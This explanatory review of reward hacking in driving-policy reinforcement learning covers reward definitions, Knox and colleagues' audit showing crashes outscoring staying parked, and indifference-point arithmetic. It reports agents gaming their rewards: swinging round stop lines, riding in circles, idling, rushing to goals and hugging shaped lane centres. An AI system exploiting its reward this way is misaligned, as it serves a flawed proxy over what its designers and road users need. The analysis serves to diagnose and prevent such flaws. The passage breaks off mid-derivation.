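# Reward hacking in reinforcement learning for driving: how reward design trades off safety and human-like behaviour

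## How a reward becomes driving behaviour

Reinforcement learning trains a computer program, called an agent, by trial and error. After each action, a reward function returns a number, and training changes the agent's behaviour to increase the total. For driving, nearly all of this training takes place in simulation because the errors include crashes. People write the reward function, and it never quite captures everything they want from a driver. Reward hacking occurs when an agent increases its total by driving in a way that its designers would reject.

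### One car, one junction

A car is approaching a junction where the light is red. Its *state* is everything about the situation that affects what happens next. The agent rarely has all of this information, so it works from an *observation*. In *What Emerges and What Breaks in Self-Play Driving*, Sisask, Tampuu and Matiisen (2026) built a simulation on a map of Tartu, Estonia. The observation there holds the positions and speeds of the 63 nearest objects, the 200 nearest pieces of road, the colours of the traffic lights, and the car's own speed and next waypoint. Ten times a second, the agent picks an *action*, which here combines one of seven accelerations with one of 13 steering angles. The *policy* is the rule that gives each action a probability based on the observation.

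The *reward* is the number that follows each step. In the Tartu simulation a car receives 0.25 for reaching a waypoint, loses up to 1 for crossing a red light's stop line, and loses more than that for a fast collision. The *return* is the sum of the rewards over a drive. Later rewards usually count for less, because a discount factor γ, slightly below 1, shrinks them at every step:

G = r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …

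Training looks for the policy with the highest expected return.

A simple calculation shows how these numbers affect driving. Suppose that γ is 0.99, that the next waypoint lies beyond the light, and that nothing else affects the reward. A car that waits for green and arrives after 15 seconds, or 150 steps, has a return of 0.25 × 0.99¹⁵⁰, about 0.06. A car that runs the light arrives after five seconds, which makes the waypoint worth 0.15, but a penalty of 1 at the three-second mark lowers its return to −0.59, so waiting is better. If the penalty is only 0.1, running the light returns 0.08 and becomes the better policy. The discount matters as much as the penalty here, but designers mostly choose it to make learning easier, without considering how much a ten-second wait at a red light should reduce the return.

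A third way through the junction is to swing into the oncoming lane. The simulator represents a red light as a coloured line across the lane entering the junction, and the penalty applies to crossing that line. A car that goes round the end of it avoids the penalty and collects its 0.15. Sisask and colleagues inspected 110 red-light violations by a trained policy in CARLA, a widely used driving simulator, and attributed about 16% to this detour, even though the training reward included a term against pointing the wrong way along a lane. Most of the rest probably occurred because CARLA penalises a car that has passed the line but not fully entered the junction when the light changes, and the training reward did not. Those cars broke a rule missing from their training rather than exploiting one it included.

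### What training does with the number

The policy is a neural network, and training adjusts its parameters, about 600,000 of them in the Tartu agents. A common way to do it is proximal policy optimization (PPO), which Schulman, Wolski and colleagues (2017) introduced in *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms* and which Li, Jin and colleagues (2025), in *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning-Based Motion Planning for Autonomous Driving*, count among the two dominant methods in their field. PPO is a policy-gradient method, meaning that it changes the action probabilities directly. It runs in a loop. Many copies of the simulator first run the current policy for a fixed number of steps. A second network, the critic, predicts the return from each situation, and the algorithm computes an advantage A for every action: how much better things went than the critic predicted. It then shifts the parameters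 so that actions with a positive advantage become more probable and actions with a negative one less so. If ρ is the new probability of an action divided by the old one, the update maximises the average of

min( ρA, clip(ρ, 1 − ε, 1 + ε)·A )

With ε at 0.2, making a successful action more than 20% more likely in one round does not increase the objective further. Schulman and colleagues tested the effect of this clipping on seven simulated robot tasks, with scores scaled so that a random policy gets 0 and the best run gets 1. The average score was 0.82 with clipping. Without it, the average was −0.39 because training collapsed on one task.

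The reward enters this loop only as a number. If a car that swung round the stop line reached its waypoint sooner than the critic predicted, the update makes swinging round more probable, just as it would reinforce a well-judged stop. One of the Tartu policies trained on 57 years of simulated driving and the other on 630, each in eight to ten days on a single graphics processor. Over that much driving, a loophole that a policy finds by chance once a month turns up hundreds of times.

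### Why the reward is a stand-in

Good driving has no natural score. *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving* (Knox, Allievi and colleagues, 2021) lists what a full account would have to measure: progress towards the destination, time, collisions, obedience to the law, fuel, wear on the vehicle, the passengers' experience, and effects on everybody outside the car, from cyclists to the people who maintain the road. These come in different units, and a reward function must combine them into one number, which means setting exchange rates, such as how many saved minutes make up for a dented door. Knox and colleagues discuss money as the common unit, but someone would still have to choose the rates. A passenger, a taxi company and a regulator would choose differently, and so might two cities.

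Delay makes the problem worse because much of the value of a drive becomes clear only at its end. A ten-minute drive at ten decisions a second contains 6,000 decisions, and the agent learns little from a single reward on arrival about which of them were good. Designers are therefore tempted to add reward shaping, extra reward for behaviour they expect to help, such as keeping to the lane centre. Shaping speeds up learning, but the agent can also earn the extra reward without driving well.

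The agent trains on a *proxy reward*, which stands in for what the designers want but differs from it somewhere. Proxies range from elaborate to simple. Dosovitskiy, Ros and colleagues (2017), in *CARLA*, used a weighted sum of five terms that rewarded speed and distance travelled towards the goal, and penalised collision damage, overlap with the pavement and overlap with the opposite lane. Cornelisse, Hunt and colleagues (2026), in *Human-like autonomy emerges from self-play and a pinch of human data*, gave +1 for reaching the goal, −1 for a collision or for leaving the road, and 0 otherwise. They point out that an agent trained on such a simple reward may well learn to arrive in reverse, sideways or on the wrong side of the road.

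### A definition of reward hacking

Informally, reward hacking means raising the proxy reward by behaviour that lowers what the designers want. Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, made this exact. Write J₁(π) and J₂(π) for the expected return of a policy π under two reward functions. The pair is *hackable* if there are policies π and π′ such that

J₁(π) < J₁(π′) and J₂(π) > J₂(π′).

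Switching from π, which waits at the light, to π′, which swings round the line, then raises the proxy return but lowers the true return.

In their example, a robot cleans a house with three equally valuable rooms. If the proxy rewards cleaning only the attic and the bedroom, no choice of rooms can score higher than another on the proxy but lower on the true reward. If it rewards cleaning only the attic, the robot scores higher by cleaning the attic than by cleaning the other two rooms, even though the owner gets one clean room instead of two. Omitting things from a reward is harmless as long as their combined value is no greater than that of any single thing included, a condition few driving rewards can meet.

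If policies can choose actions with any probabilities, a pair of rewards is unhackable only if both rank all policies the same way or one rates every policy the same. This is because a policy's return is a weighted sum of how often it takes each action in each situation, with the rewards as weights. When neither exception applies, some change in those frequencies raises one return and lowers the other. Practically every driving reward is therefore hackable by this definition, which limits its use for telling good proxies from bad. Hackability means that a harmful change in policy exists, not that training will find it.

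*Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) restates a later definition by Laidlaw and colleagues. This definition starts from a reference policy, which for a car could be ordinary human driving, and covers only proxy rewards that correlate with the true reward under that policy. Such a proxy is hackable if the policy that maximises it earns less true reward than the reference policy. This is closer to the practical worry that a car will drive worse after optimisation than the people it was meant to replace.

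Knox and colleagues prefer the term "learnable loopholes" to "reward hacking" because "hacking" blames the agent for correctly optimising the reward it received, when the flaw is in the reward the designers wrote. Their objection is reasonable, but "reward hacking" remains the usual term.

### Safe, human-like, or both

In this literature, *safe* driving mostly means few collisions and few departures from the road. Researchers often count at-fault collisions, which the tested car caused, separately from those in which another car ran into it. *Human-like* driving means behaviour that matches recorded human drivers, though studies measure the match in different ways. A car can meet one aim without the other. A car that stops at every green light to look around may avoid collisions, but it doesn't drive like a human. A perfect copy of human drivers would also copy their tailgating. Cornelisse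 and colleagues therefore report collision rates and resemblance to human traffic separately.

The direct way to make driving human-like is *imitation learning*, which uses recordings of human driving and no reward. For each recorded observation, the network outputs an action or a path, and training reduces the difference between that output and what the driver did. Its weakness is that errors build up. Yang, Wang and colleagues (2026) explain in *Post-Training in End-to-End Autonomous Driving* that a slight drift from the lane centre takes the car into situations that good drivers seldom get into. The recordings offer little guidance there, so the drift grows. *Scaling Self-Play for End-to-End Driving* (2026) gives an example in which two versions of the same planner start close to the road edge. The version trained by imitation steers too little and leaves the road. The other slows down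 and recovers because it met such positions often in training.

That second planner learned by *self-play*, in which the other road users are copies of the agent and improve along with it. Self-play needs no human data, and one system trained this way, Gigaflow, went more than 3 million simulated kilometres between incidents. But the copies can settle on conventions that human drivers don't share. When Cornelisse and colleagues trained agents by self-play on their bare reward, 1.0% of the agents collided when driving among copies of themselves, compared with 2.7% among the recorded movements of human drivers.

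A possible remedy is to fit a model to human driving and penalise the policy for straying from it. This requires a number for how far it has strayed, and the usual choice is the *KL divergence*, which measures how far one probability distribution lies from another:

D(P‖Q) = Σ P(a) ln [P(a) / Q(a)]

It is zero when the two agree and grows as they part. Suppose that at a yellow light the human model brakes with probability 0.9 and drives on with probability 0.1. For a policy that does either with probability 0.5, the divergence is 0.9 ln(0.9/0.5) + 0.1 ln(0.1/0.5), about 0.37. For one that brakes only a tenth of the time it is 1.76. The order of P and Q matters. If a policy always brakes, the divergence with the human model in first place is infinite, because the policy has ruled out something people sometimes do; with the policy in first place it is only 0.11. Cornelisse and colleagues put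 the human model first, while the general formula in Yang and colleagues' survey puts the policy first. Either way, training maximises the return minus the divergence times a chosen weight, so a departure from human habit has to earn enough reward to cover its penalty. (Some versions of PPO also penalise the divergence between the new policy and the previous one. That slows change down and has nothing to do with human driving.)

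### Where the numbers come from

Three resources supply most of the data and test roads. CARLA is an open-source simulator with towns built by digital artists. It renders camera images and uses scripted controllers to drive the other cars. Its best-known test, Bench2Drive, has 220 routes and is now the default for planners that turn camera images directly into a driving plan, according to *Comfortably Stuck* (2026). nuPlan contains a simulator and 1,282 hours of human driving in Las Vegas, Boston, Pittsburgh and Singapore. The Waymo Open Motion Dataset, described in *Large Scale Interactive Motion Forecasting for Autonomous Driving* (Ettinger, Cheng and colleagues, 2021), contains over 100,000 scenes of 20 seconds each from six US cities. Ettinger, Cheng and colleagues chose the scenes for their merges, unprotected turns and close encounters, so a policy that matches this dataset matches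 how people drive in busy moments more than on an average commute.

An *open-loop* test plays back a recorded drive and scores the car's plan by how close it comes to what the human driver did, without the car ever acting on the plan. In a *closed-loop* test the car carries out its plan, and its actions affect what happens next. The other cars may react to it or, in *log replay*, repeat their recorded movements regardless, which is why a replayed car can hit the tested car from behind.

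The choice of test can reverse the ranking of planners. *Towards learning-based planning* (Karnchanachari, Geromichalos et al., 2024) tested planners on nuPlan, where scores run from 0 to 1. In open loop, an imitation-trained planner scored 0.90, against 0.30 for a simple rule-based one that follows the lane and keeps its distance. In closed loop with log replay, the rule-based planner led by 0.73 to 0.68. Its lead was larger with reacting traffic, but that traffic followed much the same rules as the planner, which may have raised the planner's score. When *nuPlan-R* (2025) substituted learned traffic, learned planners improved and the rule-based advantage did not carry over. However, *LaWanle* (2026) cites a closed-loop test on 28 kinds of difficult events in which a rule-based planner succeeded 81% of the time, against 62% for the best of 20 learned policies.

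Closed-loop tests are slow and expensive, so researchers look for open-loop scores that predict their results. *Do Open-Loop Metrics Predict Closed-Loop Driving?* (Wang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) compared published results and found no reliable relation, across seven planners, between distance from the human path and closed-loop score. The NAVSIM benchmark's PDM score, which checks a four-second plan for collisions, road compliance, progress and comfort, was a much better predictor, with a rank correlation of 0.90 across only eight planners. The clearest exception was the planner with the best safety marks of the eight. It ranked third by PDM score but fifth in closed loop, where its caution led to penalties for driving too slowly. Some developers now use the PDM score as the reward in training, which gives the agent an incentive to find behaviour that scores well but is not good driving.

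## Flaws that can be found in a driving reward before training

Most driving rewards are weighted sums, so a designer can calculate the reward for a given drive before training. The terms vary little between studies. *A Comprehensive Review of Reinforcement Learning for Autonomous Driving* (Delavari, Khanzada and Kwon, 2025) covers around 100 papers that used the CARLA simulator. According to its table, 72 penalise collisions, 59 reward a suitable speed, 38 penalise distance from the lane centre or planned path, 26 reward reaching the goal and 21 penalise steering. Only seven penalise traffic violations such as running a red light, and only four penalise jerk, the sudden changes in acceleration that passengers feel as lurching.

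### The CARLA reward of 2017

The reward that Dosovitskiy and colleagues published with CARLA is a typical example:

r = Δd + 0.05Δv − 0.00002Δc − 2Δs − 2Δo

Each Δ is a change since the previous step. Here d is the distance covered towards the goal, in metres along the shortest route, v is the speed in km/h, and c is the collision damage so far. The variables s and o are the shares of the car's footprint that overlap the pavement and the opposite lane, each between 0 and 1.

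Every term in the reward is a change, so without discounting the total over a drive depends only on the start and the end. A car therefore gains nothing by driving in circles, since the distance it loses on the way back cancels the distance it gained. But a car that mounts the pavement loses at most 2 and gets it back on returning to the road, so a shortcut along the pavement barely lowers its total reward.

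On a 1 km route, a car that arrives at 60 km/h earns 1,003, of which 1,000 is for distance and 3 is for speed. A car that never sets off earns 0. Knox and colleagues calculated the return for a car that crashes at 60 km/h halfway along the route, fully outside its lane. It earns 500 for distance and 3 for speed, and loses 2 for leaving the lane and 0.00002 for damage. Its total is about 501, so crashing earns more than never setting off. The damage penalty has almost no effect because one metre of progress offsets 50,000 units of damage, and Knox and colleagues assumed that damage could not exceed 1 unit.

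They may have misread the scale. According to CARLA's *Measurements* page, the simulator records collisions as an accumulated impulse in kg·m/s. A 1.5-tonne car that hits a wall at 60 km/h and stops would then register about 25,000 and lose the reward for half a metre of progress. That page describes version 0.8.0 and later, which use metres. If the 2017 version used centimetres, the penalty would be about 50, and the crash would still earn about 450 more than staying parked. Dosovitskiy and colleagues suggest that their trained car seldom hit pedestrians because of the "large negative reward", but that is hard to reconcile with any of these figures.

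A progress term can also give the same score to services that passengers would not value equally. A car that always drops its passenger halfway averages about 500 under this reward, as does one that completes half its trips and cancels the rest before they begin. Knox and colleagues, who raise this problem for progress terms in general, would strongly prefer to commute with the second.

### Outcomes and methods

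Knox and colleagues turned this kind of arithmetic into eight checks, in a paper released as a preprint in 2021 and published in a journal in 2023. They applied the checks to 19 papers, including every study of reinforcement learning for driving they had found at the leading robotics and machine-learning venues. They examined ten of these papers in detail, mostly by writing to their authors for information the papers left out.

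The first check is whether a reward contains shaping that might do harm. The rule is to "specify how to measure outcomes, not how to achieve them". The rewards in 13 of the 19 papers certainly broke this rule, and those in two more arguably did. Some penalised leaving the lane centre, changing lanes, steering anything but straight ahead, or having the indicator on. These penalties are reasonable hints for ordinary driving, but each is wrong in some easily imagined situations. A penalty for changing lanes, for example, also applies to a car that moves over to give an erratic pedestrian more room.

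Genuine aims can also conflict with each other. For example, a penalty for fuel use discourages a car from accelerating out of danger. Knox and colleagues answer that a correctly weighted fuel penalty is tiny compared with the penalty for a collision, so the car would still accelerate. Giving up some of one genuine aim for another can also be better overall. But a shaping term, such as a reward for keeping to the lane centre, has no value of its own, so whatever the car gives up for it is a loss. Some kinds of shaping provably leave the best policy unchanged, but none of the eight shaped rewards that Knox and colleagues examined in detail came with such a guarantee, or with a statement of which terms were shaping and which were the real objective.

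### What a crash earns

For the second check, a designer picks two drives that almost everyone would rank the same way and tests whether the reward ranks them that way too. Knox and colleagues compared a car that crashes halfway with a car that never leaves its parking space. They could calculate both returns for nine of the ten rewards; the tenth was for a task in which collisions seemed to be impossible.

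| Task and year | Crash halfway | Never leaving | Arriving |
|---|---|---|---|
| CARLA towns, 2017 | 501 | 0 | 1,003 |
| CARLA towns with turn commands, 2018 | 16,900 | 0 | 36,000 |
| Racing game, 2018 | 532,980 | 0 | 1,065,960 |
| CARLA roundabout, 2019 | 602 | −50 | 1,225 |
| Motorway overtaking, 2019 | 674 | 0 | 1,358 |
| CARLA with a separate motion planner, 2020 | 175 | −3,711 | 550 |
| CARLA with a target speed, 2020 | 599 | 25 | 1,200 |
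| Junction without signals, 2017 | −10.1 | −1 | 0.8 |
| Driving through a crowd, 2019 | −2,342 | −120 | −31 |

(For the crowd task, Knox and colleagues print −516 for the crash, which leaves out the effect of speed on the penalty. Their later results match −2,342.)

In the first seven rows, the crash earns more than staying parked. Two of those rows fit the test poorly. One is a racing game, which shouldn't be judged by road safety standards. The other is a motorway task with a minimum speed of 40 km/h, so staying parked there means not using the car at all. Without those two, five of the remaining seven rewards still fail.

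Most of the failures occur because the car receives reward for every metre or second of driving and keeps it after a crash. Most of these studies end the drive at a collision, but this removes only the reward the car would have received afterwards. The Tartu reward of Sisask and colleagues has the same weakness. Its penalty for hitting another vehicle at v metres per second is C(1 + 0.1v), where C is a random weight between 0 and 1, and the collision ends the drive if C is at least 0.5. At 10 m/s and the highest weight, the penalty is 2, which equals the reward for eight waypoints. A car that crashes after its ninth waypoint therefore ends with more reward than a parked one, ignoring the small terms for comfort and alignment.

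Arriving earns the most in every row, so on an empty road a well-trained car would arrive, and nobody would notice that the reward ranks a crash above staying put. The ranking matters when the car can't rule out a crash, for example when it has to pull out into traffic.

### How much risk a reward allows

The third check puts a number on that risk. Suppose that a car that sets off arrives with probability p and otherwise crashes halfway. Setting off and staying parked earn the same on average when

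G(idle) = pG(success) + (1 − p)G(crash),

which gives

p = [G(idle) − G(crash)] / [G(success) − G(crash)].

Knox and colleagues use the term "indifference point" for the success rate at which a car earns as much by driving as by staying parked. A car with a lower success rate earns more by staying parked. The first seven rewards in the table have no such point, because under them even a car that is certain to crash earns more than one that stays parked.

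The junction reward comes from Isele, Rahimi and colleagues (2017), in *Navigating Occluded Intersections with Autonomous Vehicles using Deep Reinforcement Learning*. It gives +1 for getting across, −10 for a collision and −0.01 for every step of 0.2 seconds. Knox and colleagues assume that a car that stays put uses up all 100 steps allowed, that a successful crossing takes 20 steps, and that a crash comes after 10. The returns are then −1, 0.8 and −10.1, and

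p = (−1 + 10.1) / (0.8 + 10.1) ≈ 0.83.

Setting off is worthwhile as long as fewer than about one attempt in six ends in a crash. The assumed crossing time makes little difference to this threshold. Isele and colleagues' best agent averaged 5.4 seconds, or 27 steps, for this turn, and using that time changes p to 0.84.

The time limit makes more difference. Isele and colleagues raised it to 60 seconds for junctions where obstacles block the view, so that the car could creep forward and look for a gap. A car that stays put then loses 3 instead of 1, and with the other numbers unchanged, p falls to 0.65. The longer limit therefore also made it worthwhile to set off with a one-in-three chance of crashing. These calculations ignore discounting, as Knox and colleagues do throughout, but a discount factor of 0.99 at each step lowers p only from 0.87 to 0.84.

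An indifference point does not predict how the trained car will drive. At the four easier junctions, the best agent collided seven times in 40,000 attempts, a rate far below the indifference point. But when obstacles blocked the view, the agents collided in 4% to 37% of attempts, depending on the obstacle and the actions available to the agent. A reward this lenient does little to discourage such high collision rates.

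To compare rewards with human drivers, Knox and colleagues converted p into kilometres per collision. At the junction, five successful crossings of 20 metres for each crash, plus half a crossing for the crash itself, come to 0.11 km per collision. The strictest of the nine rewards, the crowd reward, subtracts 1,000 × (v² + 0.5) for a collision at v metres per second and has an indifference point of 1.02 km per collision. For the human baseline, they took US crash statistics for drivers aged 16 and 17 and multiplied the risk by 37 to account for drunkenness. Even under the crowd reward, a car could crash 2,000 times as often as this estimate for drunk teenage drivers and still break even.

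The comparison is rough because the human figures cover police-reported collisions over all kinds of driving, while the simulated trips are short and consist almost entirely of conflicts with other road users. The car in the crowd task also moved at about walking pace. Correcting for these differences would narrow the 2,000-to-1 gap but probably not close it.

Knox and colleagues point out that when a car crashes often, readers can't tell from its collision rate alone whether training failed to maximise the reward or maximised a flawed one. This problem remains even if designers treat the reward only as a training tool and judge the finished car by its collision rate. Only three of the eight papers that used reward shaping reported the return.

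### The other five checks

The fourth check looks for loopholes that an agent can learn. It normally starts from a trained car that keeps doing something undesirable, but the test itself needs only a calculation. The designer takes a drive that contains the fault, changes as little as possible to remove it, and calculates which version gets more reward. The faulty version does when the car detours round the stop line in the Tartu simulation, and when it drives in circles under any reward for speed that ignores direction. Knox and colleagues report only one loophole from their 19 papers, and it was mild. The racing car was rewarded for staying in the middle of the track, which kept it off the fastest line. They suspect that designers had already noticed and removed anything worse.

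Failing any of the four remaining checks suggests, but does not prove, that the reward is wrong. One check is for missing attributes. The 2017 CARLA reward, for example, has no term for red lights or comfort, so running a red light is penalised only if it leads to a collision.

A reward can also be checked for attributes that count the same thing twice. A reward that penalises both collisions and repair bills penalises the same dented door twice. Speed and progress overlap less obviously. The reward in *Kinematics-Aware Latent World Models for Data-Efficient Autonomous Driving* (2026) adds together a reward for distance along the lane, a reward at each step in proportion to speed, a penalty for distance from the lane centre, and a final reward or penalty. A car that drives twice as fast receives twice the speed reward at each step, but for half as many steps. Over a fixed route, the speed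 reward therefore has the same total at any speed, which makes it a second reward for distance. It encourages the car to drive faster only if future rewards are discounted or there is a time limit, and it makes the crash penalty smaller relative to the rest of the reward.

Designing a reward by trial and error is also a warning sign. A designer trains a car, dislikes how it drives, adjusts the reward's weights and trains again. All eight teams that described their design process to Knox and colleagues had worked this way. The resulting weights suit the roads, algorithm and length of training that the designer happened to use. A crash penalty that produces careful driving after a day of training in one town may not do so after a week, or in another town. Knox and colleagues accept the practice when the designer is openly tuning a shaping term, or when the designer learns something overlooked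 about the goal from a trained car's behaviour.

The last check is whether the paper describes the whole problem: the reward, the discount factor, the length of a step and the conditions that end a drive. Only one of the ten papers described all four. In the junction example, a reader who knew all three reward values but not the time limit could not tell whether p was 0.83 or 0.65.

### Larger penalties and parked cars

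The usual objection to raising the crash penalty is that the car would then learn not to move, and the indifference point shows why. An untrained car crashes on most of its attempts. If a crash earns less than staying parked, staying parked is the better choice until the car's success rate exceeds p, and a parked car gains no experience that would raise that rate. A realistic penalty makes this much worse. Drunk teenagers have roughly one collision per 2,000 km. To put the indifference point at that rate, the junction reward would need a crash penalty of about 180,000 instead of 10, and p would be about 0.99999.

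Designers do run into this problem. In *DriveMind* (2025), comparison agents trained only on penalties ended up at almost zero speed. That is partly a different fault, since those agents had nothing to gain by moving. But another comparison agent, which did get a small constant reward, also drove too cautiously because large safety penalties outweighed the rest of its reward. *Enhance Sample Efficiency and Robustness of End-to-end Urban Autonomous Driving* (2022) warns that too large a penalty for leaving the lane makes the car wait for the episode to run out, and sets the penalty at 1 per step. The same reward subtracts 200 for a collision but adds the car's speed in metres per second at every step, so 25 steps at the target speed of 8 m/s offset a crash. To deal with the parked car directly, 11 papers in the table of Delavari and colleagues end the drive when the car has not moved for some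 time.

Knox and colleagues give two replies. Training can begin from a policy that already drives reasonably well, so that its success rate is closer to p from the start. Or the designer can set the true crash penalty at a level that would be acceptable on real roads, begin training with a much smaller one, and raise it to the true level as the car improves. The smaller penalty is a form of shaping, but it is gone by the end of training, so the final policy is trained on the true reward. They add that a low fixed penalty is no solution, because a penalty small enough to let a poor driver keep practising is too small to discourage crashes once the car drives well.

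They did not test either reply, and left it to others to show that a car can learn from a reward that passes the checks. Later work gives some support. *Building reliable sim driving agents by scaling self-play* (2025) recommends enough positive reward and random exploration early in training to stop collision penalties from having unwanted effects. *CORAL* (2026) changes its reward weights as training moves through stages of increasing difficulty, and phases in a large penalty for running red lights from the second stage. But its bonus for completing a route also grows with each stage and with the length of the route, so a crash penalty would have to grow as fast just to keep its relative weight. A red-light penalty is also much easier to phase in than a crash penalty of 180,000.

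### Published rewards since the audit

The reviews published since then describe much the same rewards. *A Review of Reward Functions for Reinforcement Learning* (Abouelazm, Michel and Zöllner, 2024) lists 13 that add their terms together and nine that use hand-set weights. Nine publications leave out comfort. The simplest collision penalties are the same for a low-speed scrape as for hitting a pedestrian at high speed, and two rewards penalise hard braking, which a car may need to avoid a crash. Abouelazm and colleagues found no method for validating a driving reward other than the eight checks, and they consider it impractical to look for loopholes by hand in a domain as complex as driving. Their sample includes several of the rewards Knox and colleagues had already examined, among them those for CARLA and the junction, so it is weak evidence about newer work.

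Li and colleagues also find that most studies combine reward terms in a weighted sum. They repeat the warning against shaping but conclude that it still works in practice and that designers should watch for side effects, such as a car that follows slow traffic indefinitely. They report that better weights alone often bring little improvement because agents still favour the terms with the largest values. They call reward design an open problem but describe newer rewards that drop most of the added terms.

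None of these reviews calculates the reward a car would get for crashing or staying parked, but the published coefficients of some recent rewards make this possible. *A Safety-Oriented Self-Learning Algorithm for Autonomous Driving* (2024) gives 1.5 for each unit of distance along the lane, plus a little for speed, and subtracts 5 for a collision. If the unit is a metre, driving less than four metres is enough to offset the collision penalty, and the reward fails the second check, as the CARLA reward did seven years earlier.

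*Beyond Self-Play and Scale* (2026) gives two sets of coefficients. The simpler reward gives 2 for reaching the goal, deducts 0.5 for a collision or for leaving the road, and gives nothing for distance. Suppose each drive has one goal and a crash ends the drive. A parked car then scores 0 and a crashed one −0.5, so the reward passes the check that seven of the nine older ones failed. But p is only 0.5/2.5, or 0.2, so a car that crashes on four drives out of five scores the same on average as one that stays parked. The more complex reward deducts 3 for a collision. If its smaller terms make no difference, p rises to 0.6, still well below the 0.83 of the junction reward from 2017.

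## What driving agents do with a flawed reward

Calculating returns shows which behaviour a reward favours, but not whether an agent will learn it in training. To find that out, someone has to train an agent and watch what it does. These observations often reach other researchers only as anecdotes, so *AI Finds A Way* (Dharna, Lu and colleagues, 2026) collects 26 first-hand accounts from across machine learning. It distinguishes agents that game the training signal from agents that break limits their environment was supposed to impose. Driving agents have done both, though some of the best-known exploits are supported by argument rather than a recorded run.

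### Rewards an agent can collect again and again

In the classic example, from *Learning to Drive a Bicycle Using Reinforcement Learning and Shaping* (1998), Randløv and Alstrøm trained an agent to balance a simulated bicycle and ride it to a goal. They rewarded it for moving towards the goal but did not penalise it for moving away. The agent rode in circles around the starting point, because it earned reward on the half of each lap that approached the goal and could ride the other half without penalty.

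If the goal is far away, an agent circling with radius r rides 2πr metres per lap and earns as much as it would for riding 2r metres straight toward the goal. Circling therefore earns only about a third as much per metre, but it can continue after a direct ride would have ended. Without discounting or a bonus for arrival, the circling agent has earned more once it has ridden more than about three times the length of the direct route. The 2017 CARLA reward prevents this by subtracting lost distance. Knox and colleagues describe circling as a common loophole in reinforcement learning generally, but they found no case this blatant in the driving papers they reviewed.

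During training, a motorway agent in *Adversarial Agent Behavior Learning in Autonomous Driving Using Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2025) changed back and forth between two or three lanes indefinitely when the neighbouring lanes were empty. The reward was probably about the same in every empty lane, so the agent gained nothing by weaving, and training did not favour any one lane. The designers added a constant reward for driving in the rightmost lane and tuned it until the car behaved reasonably. This reward shaping also discourages the car from moving left to overtake.

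### Crashes that cost too little

Earlier in the same project, the designers had set a high reward for speed. The resulting policy only accelerated, and its drives soon ended in collisions. It may not have been the best policy even for that reward, since a fast car that avoids crashing collects speed reward for longer. The designers greatly reduced the speed reward.

The Tartu simulation by Sisask and colleagues shows more clearly how the collision penalty affects driving. Each car has its own random reward weights, which the policy observes, so a single policy learns to drive for many different rewards. Of the collisions recorded in the last tenth of one training run, 49% involved at least one car with a collision weight below 0.1, although only 19% of randomly chosen pairs would include such a car. Pairs in which both weights were below 0.1 made up 1% of all pairs but 8% of collisions.

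Part of this effect may instead arise because a car with a weight below 0.5 can carry on after a collision and crash again. Cars with a very low weight on the penalty for hitting the road edge left the road more often, but here too, raising the weight above about 0.25 made no further difference.

### Standing still, or ending the drive

A car can avoid most penalties by not moving. The agents in *DriveMind* that trained only on penalties ended up at almost zero speed. More often, the evidence is a rule meant to prevent this problem, which shows that designers expect it but not that they observed it. *Action Space Reduction Strategies for Reinforcement Learning in Autonomous Driving* (2025) ends a drive when the car has gone more than 500 steps without getting closer to its goal, to prevent idling. *MicroRacer* (2022), a racing simulator for teaching, gives a negative reward to cars that drive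 too slowly.

A car may also stop because its policy drives poorly. When Sisask and colleagues tested their policies in CARLA, the cars became blocked in 17% of scenarios. Some pulled out to pass a vehicle and met an oncoming car, and both cars braked and neither made way. Others stopped halfway round a tight bend even though they had enough room to finish it, possibly because the policies had never trained on CARLA's roads. Under the Tartu reward, these cars could have earned reward by driving on to more waypoints, so stopping was a mistake rather than an exploit.

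If every step costs something, a car may do better by ending the drive, even with a crash. Suppose the car loses c at each step, has T steps left and no prospect of reaching the goal. Crashing at once is the better choice if the crash penalty is smaller than

c(1 − γᵀ) / (1 − γ).

With γ at 0.99, the discounted penalties for waiting never add up to more than 100c, where c is the penalty per step. The junction reward of Isele and colleagues has a penalty of 0.01 per step and 10 for a collision, so the waiting penalties total less than 1 and crashing deliberately never improves the return. Under one of the CARLA rewards that Knox and colleagues compare, crashing is better than staying put, because a car that never leaves ends with −3,711 and one that crashes halfway ends with 175. In driving, the evidence for this exploit comes more from calculations than from observed behaviour. *Scaling Self-Play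 for End-to-End Driving* removes the opportunity by stopping a car where it crashed, without ending its episode. The stopped car then becomes an obstacle for the others.

### Shaping that the agent follows too closely

Jaritz and colleagues (2018) trained a racing car with a reward for staying near the track centre, which kept it off the fastest line. They explained that "the car will always try to remain in the track center" (quoted by Knox and colleagues).

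An agent that receives enough reward for staying near the centre line will do so even when another line is faster. Take a right-angle bend whose centre line has a radius of 50 metres, with four metres of usable track on either side. A driver who enters on the outside, touches the inside edge in the middle of the bend and leaves on the outside follows an arc with a radius of about 73 metres. With the same grip, maximum cornering speed grows with the square root of the radius, so this driver can go about 21% faster than one on the centre line. *MicroRacer* avoids the problem by using speed as its only positive reward, and warns students that extra terms can lead to worse driving.

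The Tartu cars follow their lane-centre reward term closely. For each car, the simulation randomly shifts the point of highest lane-centre reward by up to 30 centimetres to the left or right. The cars' positions cluster tightly around the shifted point, except near the right-hand limit, where the road edge probably leaves too little room. Following the term this closely is mostly harmless on an ordinary road, but the car loses reward whenever it has to move over for a cyclist.

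### Rushing to the goal

Many self-play simulators give each car a destination and remove the car when it arrives. Cornelisse and Vinitsky (2024), in *Human-compatible driving partners through data-regularized self-play reinforcement learning*, did this with a reward of 1 for arrival and 0 for everything else. Chang, Rangesh and colleagues (2025), in *SPACeR*, point out that this design encourages cars to accelerate unnaturally. It also makes the task easier as the drive goes on, because every arrival leaves less traffic. When simulators leave the cars in place instead, most of them stop dead at the goal.

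Cornelisse and colleagues trained agents with a reward of 1 for reaching the goal and −1 for crashing, and a discount factor of 0.99. Agents trained by self-play alone rushed to the goal, finishing in 38 steps on average, or 3.8 seconds at ten steps per second. Agents trained with an additional penalty for departing from human driving took 64 steps, or 6.4 seconds. Even 6.4 seconds may be fast, because each goal is the last recorded position of a human driver, up to nine seconds into the scene.

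The self-play agents mostly followed the recorded driver's route but at a different speed. On average they were 13.3 metres ahead of or behind the driver, but only 2.4 metres to one side. The human-likeness penalty reduced these errors to 5.6 and 1.3 metres.

Discounting explains why rushing pays. An arrival after 38 steps is worth 0.99³⁸, or 0.683, and one after 64 steps is worth 0.526, so the fast drive earns 30% more. Now let the fast car crash with probability q, at the same step at which it would have arrived, and let the slow car never crash. The two have the same expected return when

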